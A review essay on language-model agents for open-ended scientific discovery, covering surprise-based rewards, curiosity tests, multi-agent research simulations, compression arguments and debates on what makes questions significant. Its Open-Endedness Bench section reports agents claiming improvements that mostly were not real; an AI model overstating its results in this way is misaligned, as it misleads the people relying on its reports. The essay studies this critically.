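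## Language-model agents that choose hypotheses by surprise

A language model can put a hypothesis into words and write the code to test it, so it can look for any relationship among the variables in a dataset, whereas the droplet robot explored only speeds and droplet counts. This gives it far more hypotheses than it can test. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) proposed choosing among them by Bayesian surprise, the distance between a language model's beliefs before and after it sees the evidence.

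A person gives AutoDiscovery a dataset and a description of it, but no research question. One copy of the language model proposes an analysis, another predicts its result, and others write the code, interpret the output and check that the code followed the plan. The instructions call the first copy "a curious researcher who is interested in open-ended research". They also encourage it to combine columns into new variables, study subsets of the data and use complex statistics. People therefore still suggest what kind of research to do, even though they don't choose the question.

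### From answers to a reward

To find out what the model believes, the system asks it n times whether the hypothesis is true, at a setting that lets its answers vary. If k of the answers are "true", the system represents the belief as

Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k),

a distribution over how likely the data are to support the hypothesis. The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). The system then shows the model the experimental results, asks n more times and adds the new answers to the old ones. With k′ "true" answers in the second round, the belief becomes

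Beta(1 + k + k′, 1 + (n − k) + (n − k′)).

The reward is 1 if the mean crosses one half and 0 otherwise. A mean that starts at exactly one half counts as crossing if it moves at all. The table shows four invented cases with ten answers in each round.

| "True" before | "True" after | Belief before | Belief after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | Beta(9, 3), mean 0.75 | Beta(10, 12), mean 0.45 | 1 |
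| 8 | 3 | Beta(9, 3), mean 0.75 | Beta(12, 10), mean 0.55 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | Beta(9, 3), mean 0.75 | Beta(19, 3), mean 0.86 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | Beta(6, 6), mean 0.50 | Beta(12, 10), mean 0.55 | 1 |

In the first case the Kullback-Leibler divergence is about 3.5 bits. In the third it is about 0.84 bits, but that case gets no reward because the experiment only confirmed what the model expected. The last case gets the same reward as the first, although one extra "true" could easily be due to chance.

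This rule does little to filter out trivia. A model can only guess at an arbitrary yes-or-no entry in a table, so it will be wrong about half the time, and looking up the entry will then earn the full reward. An experiment that confirms a physical law the model already accepts earns no reward.

The system combines the two rounds of answers because new evidence tends to override a language model's earlier beliefs. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan, which GPT-4o initially gave a probability of 0.96. After it was given 25 statements for and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51. Combining both rounds gave 0.74, which preserves some of the original confidence. A revision in February 2026 replaced true-or-false answers with five options, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and made the reward grow with the change in the mean,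 so a small change now earns little reward.

### Searching for the next surprise

Unlike expected information gain, this surprise can't rank experiments before the system runs them. AutoDiscovery instead assumes that surprises cluster. It arranges its hypotheses in a tree, and the model reads all the earlier results on a branch before it extends that branch. Each branch gets the score

(surprises found) / N + C √(2 ln M / N),

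where N is the number of visits to the branch, M is the number of visits to its parent, and C sets how strongly the search favours rarely visited branches.

Suppose a parent has had 100 visits. One branch has produced 12 surprises in 40 visits, and another has produced 1 in 5 visits. With C at 1, the scores are about 0.78 and 1.56, so the search tries the less explored branch. With C at 0, which Agarwal and colleagues call greedy search, it would stay with the first branch because its success rate is higher.

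The researchers tested the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. With GPT-4o, it found 5 to 29% more surprises than the other search methods given the same reward, and it did best on 17 of the datasets. With o4-mini, a stronger model trained to reason at length, greedy search did just as well, perhaps because o4-mini proposed fewer duplicates.

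Some surprising results may be false positives. If a dataset contains no real effects, 500 tests at the usual 5% threshold will still produce about 25 positive results. A reward for surprise favours these errors, because a positive result for an implausible hypothesis shifts the model's estimate of whether it is true. Annotators who checked 175 experiments on one dataset judged about 98% to be valid and correctly implemented, but such experiments can still give positive results by chance.

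### Surprising to people, but not more interesting

Agarwal and colleagues then compared Bayesian surprise with three simpler rewards, which come from asking the model directly whether a hypothesis is surprising, interesting or useful. They recruited raters online, all with a master's degree or doctorate in science, engineering or mathematics. Three raters judged each of the 1,620 hypotheses, which came from four datasets. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

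| What guided the search | Surprising to people | Interesting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked if surprised | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked if interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked if useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The raters shared the model's surprise in about 67% of cases, compared with 11 to 21% for the other rewards. The survey asked how strongly they believed each hypothesis, so "surprising" presumably means that the data contradicted their guess. If so, the result shows mainly that GPT-4o's expectations resemble those of educated people, so the model's surprise can roughly stand in for theirs. The raters were experts only in a loose sense, since some said they knew little about the dataset or its field.

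Ratings for interest and usefulness hardly differ between rewards. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that both ideas are too vague to measure reliably, but it could also mean that Bayesian surprise finds nothing more interesting than the simpler rewards do. Either way, the study does not show that surprise leads to more important results. It was also a weak test of this, because the survey asked whether it would be useful to know if a hypothesis was true, so people rated the question rather than the surprising answer.

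Agarwal and colleagues chose surprise partly because a 2023 study by Feng Shi and James Evans linked surprising combinations of research contents and contexts to scientific impact. But authors and reviewers have already judged published research to be worth reporting, and AutoDiscovery has no such filter.

### Beliefs that change as evidence accumulates

The original system also left out its earlier findings when it measured surprise. Suppose it finds, unexpectedly, that savings do not predict body weight. It may then test the same claim for men, for women and for each region, and every version counts as surprising again because the system measures the model's belief without taking the first result into account.

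In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed specialists in neuroscience and social science each hypothesis with the five most similar earlier ones and their results. The specialists judged that earlier discoveries already largely implied 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

To fix this, the researchers retrieve the 25 most similar earlier discoveries and show them to the model before asking what it believes. The original method counted an average of about 85 surprises in runs of 200 hypotheses. With the retrieved evidence, 53.5% of these were no longer surprising, but some other results became surprising, so the total fell by 37%. Showing the model every earlier discovery worked slightly less well and, in longer runs, used about eight times as much text.

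Rewarding the corrected measure of surprise did not by itself help the search find more surprises, so Agarwal and colleagues also changed how the system picks its next hypothesis. It now discards duplicates, prioritizes hypotheses unlike those already tested, and skips any for which earlier discoveries shift the model's belief by more than 0.2. Over 500 experiments, these changes produced about 41 more surprises than the original search, an increase of 31%. Removing duplicates accounted for about half of the gain.

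Skipping such hypotheses can miss anomalies that could overturn a theory. Suppose the model starts out undecided about a hypothesis, earlier discoveries raise its belief to 0.9, and the experiment would have shown that the hypothesis is false. The filter removes the hypothesis before the system runs the experiment. The researchers acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when evidence conflicts. They also measured success by counting surprises, so the 31% gain does not show whether the additional surprises mattered.

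### Sampling or curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argued in November 2026 that current language-model agents sample instead of being curious. Once training ends, a model is a fixed function from the text in its context to probabilities for the next word. Raising the randomness, generating many answers or searching a tree of ideas changes the output but not the function. They set five conditions for a curious agent and suggested behavioural tests for the first four.

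| Condition | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| It predicts how the world will respond to its actions, not just what it will write itself | Score its predictions against what happens |
| Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes | Its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent that did not make the observations |
| It chooses actions for what it expects to learn | Between equally useful actions it prefers the more informative one, and stops doing so when the learning signal is removed |
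| It keeps the improvement after the observations leave its context | Its accuracy survives clearing the context, but not deleting its stored memory |
| It decides for itself what to investigate | None |

An agent must meet the fifth condition only if it is to count as open-ended. Many methods described as curious fail at least one of the first four. One method rewards a model for writing text to which it assigns low probability. This reward measures how varied the model's output is and teaches the model nothing about the world. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves useful programs and retrieves them later, but it does not choose actions to improve its predictions.

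Amayuelas and colleagues view AutoDiscovery more favourably because it bases its choices on expected learning. They say it comes closest to meeting the fifth condition, though only within datasets that people supply. The original version arguably fell short of the second condition, because earlier results did not change the beliefs it used to measure surprise. Retrieving past discoveries addresses this. It also helps with the fourth condition, because the discoveries are stored outside the model's context.

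A fixed function can still learn from its input. A language model's predictions often improve as observations accumulate in its context, which some researchers describe as implicit Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this in-context learning can satisfy the first two conditions. They object that it does not make the agent seek informative observations, and that what the agent has learned disappears when the observations leave the context.

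In June 2026, Elmoznino and colleagues had already supplied part of what is missing. They froze a sequence model's weights and trained a separate policy to choose the observations that most improved the model's later predictions. In controlled experiments, the policy learned to explore optimally. An agent can therefore act to learn even when the weights of the model that learns stay fixed. Their proof that such rewards can't always equal the information gain still applies, because an observation may help to predict what follows only by describing the current situation. The work also leaves open how to keep what the model learned beyond the context.

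Frozen weights therefore do not show whether an agent is curious. The proposed tests would be better evidence. Amayuelas and colleagues concede that when learning may happen inside a network, one should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. This conclusion is weaker than their main claim that current agents do not explore curiously.

### Rediscovering published findings

Other studies use no calculated reward and let the agents decide which direction to take. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used Station, a simulated research community in which six agents run experiments, write papers and read each other's work. Three agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. The agents had no internet access, and nobody intervened during a run.

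Du and Chung gave the agents the main question from each of three recent machine-learning papers but withheld the findings, which they had divided into 10 to 12 parts. Another model then judged how many parts the agents' reports had recovered. The other systems had the same total experiment time.

| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, with three different models |
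|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing agent form internal plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do language-model outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |

Station recovered 62.7% on average. Much of its success seems to come from making agents persist. Each agent had to commit to a research proposal for a fixed period, and a supervising agent refused most requests to switch. Every 50 turns the agents also had to reassess their work, often from the viewpoint of a human researcher in the field. When Du and Chung removed both mechanisms, recovery on the planning question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%.

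The agents answered questions better than they chose them. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them only 1 or 2 points out of 5 because they dealt with minor details. Agents also preferred questions that were easy to measure, which Du and Chung call the streetlight effect. In the task about time, they often tried to improve the networks' memory instead of explaining how it worked, probably because they could track their progress with a performance score.

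People had already done much of the choosing by picking questions that had led to selected conference papers, providing the trained models or other experimental materials, and writing the prompts that reminded agents what human researchers value. Asking whether a game-playing agent forms plans also suggests that plans are worth looking for.

Two further tasks had no withheld paper. In one, the agents studied subliminal learning, where one language model passes a trait, such as a liking for cats, to another through unrelated data such as lists of numbers. People again supplied the topic and some general directions. The agents found that the trait transferred best when the number of adjustable directions in training was intermediate, which matched concurrent human work. They also restored a failed transfer by training only the model's early layers, which Du and Chung believe is new. In the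 other task, on errors in describing images, the agents halved the output of part of a model's last two layers, which raised its correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40.

### Thirty hours without a task

The island agents of Cloos and colleagues, called Eko, had no research question. The main experiment ran 13 of them on Claude Opus 4.7. Every hour the researchers reset the island and cleared the agents' context, but the agents kept their notes. Their model weights never changed, so anything they learned had to be in those notes.

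The agents did better than beginners in three of the four later tests. They put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for beginners. Eight of the 13 agents built more than two five-block towers in an hour, compared with 2 of 13 beginners. The tallest towers in both groups were about the same height.

Cloos and colleagues then deleted individual ideas from the notes. One agent had learned that throwing a rock hard enough creates new blocks. Without that note, it built two towers on average instead of six. Another agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the high point after losing its note on throwing in mid-jump, a technique the island's designers had not known was possible. This comes close to the proposed test for the fourth condition, although it measured skill instead of prediction.

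Notes also preserved mistakes. One agent had written that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and had to throw them. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note. Another agent never recorded the technique for jumping onto platforms, and it never reached one. It drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, but it learned little from the drawings about the unexplored parts of the island.

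Here people supplied the island, its physics and six commands, and they added the rock's block-making effect to see whether agents would find it. They prompted the agents to continue doing whatever they wanted, but also to review their notes regularly so that they would not forget what they had learned. In the file, they described the agents as curious and as loving to explore and learn new things. The behaviour therefore shows what a language model does when it has a curious character and a good notebook, not what it would do without direction.

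### Agents that believe their own results

A drive based on surprise, progress or discovery depends on agents reading their experiments correctly. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined this in the logs of 119 existing runs on 12 engineering tasks, such as improving a chip design or training a small language model faster. People set every task and its measure of success. A language model extracts the agent's claims and actions, and a program checks each quotation against the log. The program counts a claim as supported only if an experiment the agent ran supports it. The method does not use the final score.

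Two benchmarks recorded the true result of each experiment. In the one on speeding up model training, only 16% of the improvements that agents claimed were real, and random variation between runs was larger than the effect of most changes. Of the 324 follow-up experiments in that benchmark, 194 built on an improvement that had not happened. In the one on chip design, 29% of claimed improvements were real. Results on which agents gave no verdict were real improvements about as often.

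These agents sought high scores rather than surprise, but mistaking a lucky run for a discovery would also mislead a curious agent. It would earn a reward from noise and then look for more nearby. It would also seem to have learned something from the experiment, unlike an agent watching a noisy TV.

Shi and colleagues also compared the best and worst runs of each task. On 9 of 10 tasks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. In chip design, the fourth and later attempts at an idea took up 36% of the experiments but brought only 10% of the real improvement. In Station, by contrast, agents did better when they had to persist. But they were committed to a direction of research and could try many ideas within it, and their tasks required explanations that built on earlier findings. The engineering agents had a score to improve, and repeated attempts at one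 idea soon brought little further improvement. An agent without human goals would have to recognise which situation it was in before deciding whether to continue or move on.

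## Whether learnability can stand in for importance

An agent could read its experiments correctly, avoid noise and know when to drop an idea, and still spend all its time on card games. The signals described so far mostly measure properties of the learner, such as its surprise, its progress or its chance of success. Importance seems to depend on other things, such as what a piece of knowledge explains and what people can do with it. A learning signal can replace a judgement of importance only if the two usually agree.

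### Broad laws save more bits

The main reason to expect them to agree comes from compression. A law that covers many observations shortens the record of all of them at once, so an agent that wants a shorter record should look for broad laws. If a rule takes K bits to state and saves b bits on each of N observations, the total saving is

N × b − K.

Suppose an agent has recorded water levels at many harbours. A general theory of tides takes 500 bits to state and saves 5 bits on each of 10,000 readings, for a net saving of 49,500 bits. A rule that fits the quirks of one harbour takes 50 bits to state and saves 8 bits per reading, but that harbour has only 100 readings, so the net saving is 750 bits. The theory saves more than the local rule once it covers more than 250 readings.

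Schmidhuber argues that a compressed history is also useful to any system with goals, because simple explanations of the past usually reflect regularities that continue. He explicitly assumes that, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help with prediction and later tasks.

The argument works only if N reflects how many cases a law covers in the world, but N counts only the observations in the agent's record. The two are correlated when nature or another person supplies a broad sample. An agent that chooses its own observations can take them all at one harbour. After 10,000 readings there, the local rule saves 79,950 bits and the theory of tides still saves 49,500, so the local rule now ranks higher.

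The timing of the reward adds to the problem. Most of the theory's value lies in later readings from other oceans, but the agent gets no reward for these once it knows the theory. It can therefore get more reward by inventing new patterns.

Schmidhuber might not count this as a failure. He describes curiosity as the desire to "create or discover" regular data, and he treats art and science as products of the same drive. An agent that composes tunes with unfamiliar patterns behaves as his theory predicts. The claim that compression leads to deep science in particular holds only if the agent can find new patterns in nature more easily than it can make them. This is roughly true of an astronomer, who can't rearrange the planets, but it isn't true of an agent with a computer, and the encryption machine is the extreme case.

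### Discoveries nobody planned

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman extend the lesson of novelty search to science and invention. They argue that an ambitious objective is a poor guide because the steps that lead to it rarely resemble it. Vacuum tubes made early electronic computers possible, but their developers were not trying to build a computer. Someone trying to build a computer a century earlier would have had no reason to work on vacuum tubes.

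Their main example is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked from a set of random variations. Visitors could also continue from pictures that others had saved. Stanley bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face, whose eyes turned into wheels. When researchers later programmed a computer to evolve pictures directly towards images that Picbreeder's visitors had found, the computer usually failed.

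This supports the advice not to aim at a single distant goal. But on Picbreeder a person judged what was interesting at every step, so it doesn't show that a search can do without that judgement. Stanley and Lehman don't claim otherwise. In algorithms they use novelty as a rough substitute for interestingness, but they tell scientists to trust their own sense of what is interesting. They also suggest that funding bodies should sometimes back proposals that divide expert reviewers, which would give individual taste more weight than funding by consensus does.

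Taste matters even when nobody knows where a search will lead. Suppose a discovery lies ten steps away, each step offers ten options, and only one option at each step leads on. A searcher who picks at random gets there on average once in ten billion attempts, while one whose taste is right half the time gets there once in 1,024. Keeping every option open, as an archive of novel solutions tries to do, would mean keeping ten billion options by the tenth step.

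In this example, the instinct has to identify which options will be fruitful. Learnability might help a little, since an agent won't get far with an option it can't learn from. But a trained scientist's instinct also draws on what has proved fruitful in other fields, which an agent's recent error rates don't reflect.

### Counting grains of sand

A version of the triviality problem arose in philosophy when philosophers asked whether the aim of inquiry is simply to believe truths. In *For the Love of Truth?* (2001), Ernest Sosa imagines someone on a beach who scoops up a handful of sand and counts the grains. The count is a new truth, but Sosa finds it hard to see any value in having it unless somebody was already interested in the number.

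A drive that counts information can't make that distinction. If the person on the beach considers every number up to a million equally likely, an exact count provides about 20 bits. Learning which of 1,000 candidate drugs cures a disease provides about 10. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives a similar example. Anyone can produce an open problem by asking for the 10^10^10th digit of π, but the answer would not be worth the attention.

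Compression progress avoids the objection in the sand example as it stands, because writing down one count doesn't shorten the record of anything else. Learning progress mostly avoids it too, since a single count leaves nothing to practise except counting. But the objection still applies to both when a regularity is trivial. An agent that weighs each handful can learn to predict the count from the weight. This is a real rule that the agent can test and use to compress its notes, but most people still wouldn't care about it.

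In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), Alvin Goldman evaluates practices such as journalism and court procedure by how far they lead people to true beliefs. To keep trivial truths from counting, he considers only questions that interest somebody, including questions that people would care about if they thought of them. Applying this standard to a machine requires someone to supply the questions, or at least predict which ones people would care about.

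Tao's explanation separates two tests that learnability signals tend to merge. He says most easily generated problems either show no sign of leading to insights or connections with other questions, or are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from the attempt. The second test is close to the learnability score p(1 − p), which is zero for tasks an agent always or never solves. The score doesn't measure the first, which is about the problem's links to the rest of mathematics. So an agent using the score could reject the digit of π as impossible but would accept an equally pointless problem of moderate difficulty.

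### Do human interests decide what is significant?

Studying grains of sand is sometimes worthwhile. A coastal engineer may want to know their size because it affects how quickly a beach erodes. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher generalises from cases like this. He denies that science has a single goal that holds for every time and place, and he compares theories to maps. An underground railway map can distort distances and leave out the streets but still be the right one for a passenger. No map is best for every purpose, and Kitcher thinks the same of scientific accounts of nature.

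On this view, a research question gets its significance from links to other questions. People study one gene because it helps to explain how embryos develop, and they want to understand embryos for medical reasons or out of human curiosity. These links eventually end in human interests. An agent without human goals could discover many of the links by checking whether one answer helps to produce another, but it would have no basis for deciding where they should end.

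The natural reply is that some explanations are better regardless of what anyone wants, and Kitcher himself once gave a version of it. In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), he argued that science explains by reusing a few patterns of reasoning to derive many phenomena, which is close to compression. This also suggests that two civilisations with different needs would both value the conservation of energy, since each could use it to work out things it cared about.

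The reply is right that once we have decided which phenomena a theory should cover, it is an objective matter whether one theory derives more of them from fewer assumptions than another. But the result depends heavily on what we list as a phenomenon. The harbour rule explains 10,000 phenomena if each reading counts as one, and only one if the whole harbour does. Unification therefore reduces the role of human interests but doesn't remove it, since we still have to choose the list.

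Even expert mathematicians can disagree about which problems are significant. FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board reviewed them for mathematical interest. Thomas Bloom, a board member, warns that tastes differ widely, even within the board, and expects every mathematician to be baffled by the inclusion of some problems. Mathematicians can disagree about which good problems are best and still agree almost completely that remote digits of π are worthless. A machine might therefore learn to avoid the worst questions from general principles, but still need someone's taste to choose among the rest.

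### Usefulness across many goals

A possible compromise is to value knowledge by how much it helps with many different goals, so that no single human goal has to be built in. For a discovery d, let

U(d) = Σ w(g) × (payoff on goal g with d − payoff on goal g without d),

where w(g) is the weight given to goal g. This extends the earlier transfer sum from practice tasks to goals of any kind, and it gives reach a measure that doesn't depend on the agent's own record.

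In an invented example, an agent makes two discoveries that each shorten its record by 1,000 bits. Discovery A is a method for solving a type of equation, and discovery B is the winning strategy for a card game the agent made up. Compression progress rewards them equally. The table shows how many tasks each discovery helps with, assuming it helps by the same amount every time.

| Tasks counted | Helped by A | Helped by B |
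|---|---|---|
| 1,000 problems from laboratories and engineering firms | 50 | 0 |
| Only those problems that somebody had posed before the discovery | 3 | 0 |
| Only the medical problems among the 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,000 problems and 200 variants of the card game | 50 | 200 |

The discoveries are the same in every row. A is clearly more valuable than B on the first list, which is the result the compromise was meant to give, but B is four times as valuable as A on the last list.

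Counting every possible goal equally, instead of choosing a list, brings back the original problem. Suppose a coin has landed out of sight and a drug has an even chance of working. For every goal whose payoff depends on the coin, there is a matching goal with the same payoffs that depends on the drug. Averaged over all goals, knowing how the coin landed is therefore worth exactly as much as knowing whether the drug works. Like expected information gain, with its built-in logarithmic score, this average does not depend on what the information is about. It is higher for a law that bears on fifty outcomes than for a fact that bears on one, but the agent can add outcomes by inventing more card games.

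Another option is to exclude tasks that the agent made up. That would rule out B but be hard to apply fairly, because much of pure mathematics consists of puzzles mathematicians set themselves. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) rate the result's practical value as none. Some algorithms no longer need to rely on chance, but the versions that do were already fast. They also call its significance unprecedented, because many results that had depended on an unproved assumption now hold without it, and four other papers released at the same time cite it. The theorem's measured value therefore depends on the list of tasks used, and is almost zero for engineering tasks but high for theorems.

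The count also changes over time. On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which places all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function on the line with real part 1/2. The October theorem about the function is now a special case of this result, so its remaining value lies mainly in its methods.

Methods can turn up in places nobody would have predicted. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in changing systems. He found it in the model's solutions to two problems that he says could hardly be further apart. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expects some of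 the ideas to become useful once people understand them. If he is right, a score calculated in October would have been too low for some of these ideas, and nobody could have said which ones.

Scoring discoveries by their usefulness for a list of tasks would probably filter out most card games and tables, provided that someone else keeps the list. People would still have to decide what goes on it, but that takes much less work than judging the value of each discovery.

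### The famous problems of 2026

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Machines found these results, which are important by almost any standard, so the worries above may seem out of date.

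But djbinder ranks the problems by how often papers mention them. A problem gets onto such a list because mathematicians have spent years writing about it, so the count measures how well AI can solve problems that people have chosen, not whether AI would have chosen them.

How people use the models fits this reading. Anderson's *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026) gives a mocking recipe: find a problem that a respected mathematician liked enough to publicise, paste it into a language model, add some encouragement and wait an hour or two. As late as August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) traced AI's greatest mathematical successes to questions posed by one man, Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another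 27%.

The models make choices while they work. The October proof settles whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. It relies on two other new theorems from the same release. Choosing a useful intermediate theorem takes judgement, but the target determines what counts as useful.

Language models can also rank problems by importance. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) asks several models to compare problems in pairs, and the October release covered 90 of its top 500. The criteria include reach across fields and practical impact, but also historical fame and wider recognition, which measure human attention directly. The models choose from a pool of 1,273 existing problems, so they don't have to come up with problems themselves. ProofAtlas says the ranking is not an expert consensus.

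OpenAI's results seem to count against one part of the stepping-stone argument, because its model was given ambitious objectives directly and often reached them, using about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation on average. Stanley and Lehman could reply that objectives work well when the goal is only one step away, which their book accepts. Many of these problems may have been that close for a strong enough solver, because mathematicians had already published the necessary ideas. The zeta proof supports this reply, since Leech and colleagues report that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

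It remains unclear where the next ideas will come from. Tao argues that when people use AI to attack a stated problem directly, they get the solution but lose the lessons, insights and new targets that a slower route would have produced. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, makes the related point that solving problems was always a proxy for understanding. Famous problems served as landmarks because solving one reliably indicated a new idea.

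Difficulty helped mathematicians find good questions for the same reason. A problem that resisted known methods but gave way to a new one showed where there was something to learn. Tao says that AI has flattened these differences in difficulty in many areas, and that identifying a promising problem is now the scarce resource. The same flattening should weaken signals based on learnability. If a solver succeeds 99% of the time on both a deep question and a contrived one, p(1 − p) is about 0.01 for each. As the solver gets stronger, its success rate becomes less useful for judging which of the two deserves attention.

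Some mathematicians doubt that importance is only something to be discovered. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) objects that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, and says they should ask what they want to happen instead. If a community partly decides what its subject is about, an agent would be following human goals if it predicted those decisions perfectly, and working on a different subject if it ignored them.

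Researchers could test how well a model chooses questions by training it only on mathematics published before some date, then asking it to propose 100 questions. They could compare these with 100 that mathematicians posed around the same time by giving both sets to the same solver and counting how often each answer helped in later work on unrelated problems. To keep the comparison fair, they would have to choose the later problems without knowing which questions came from the model.
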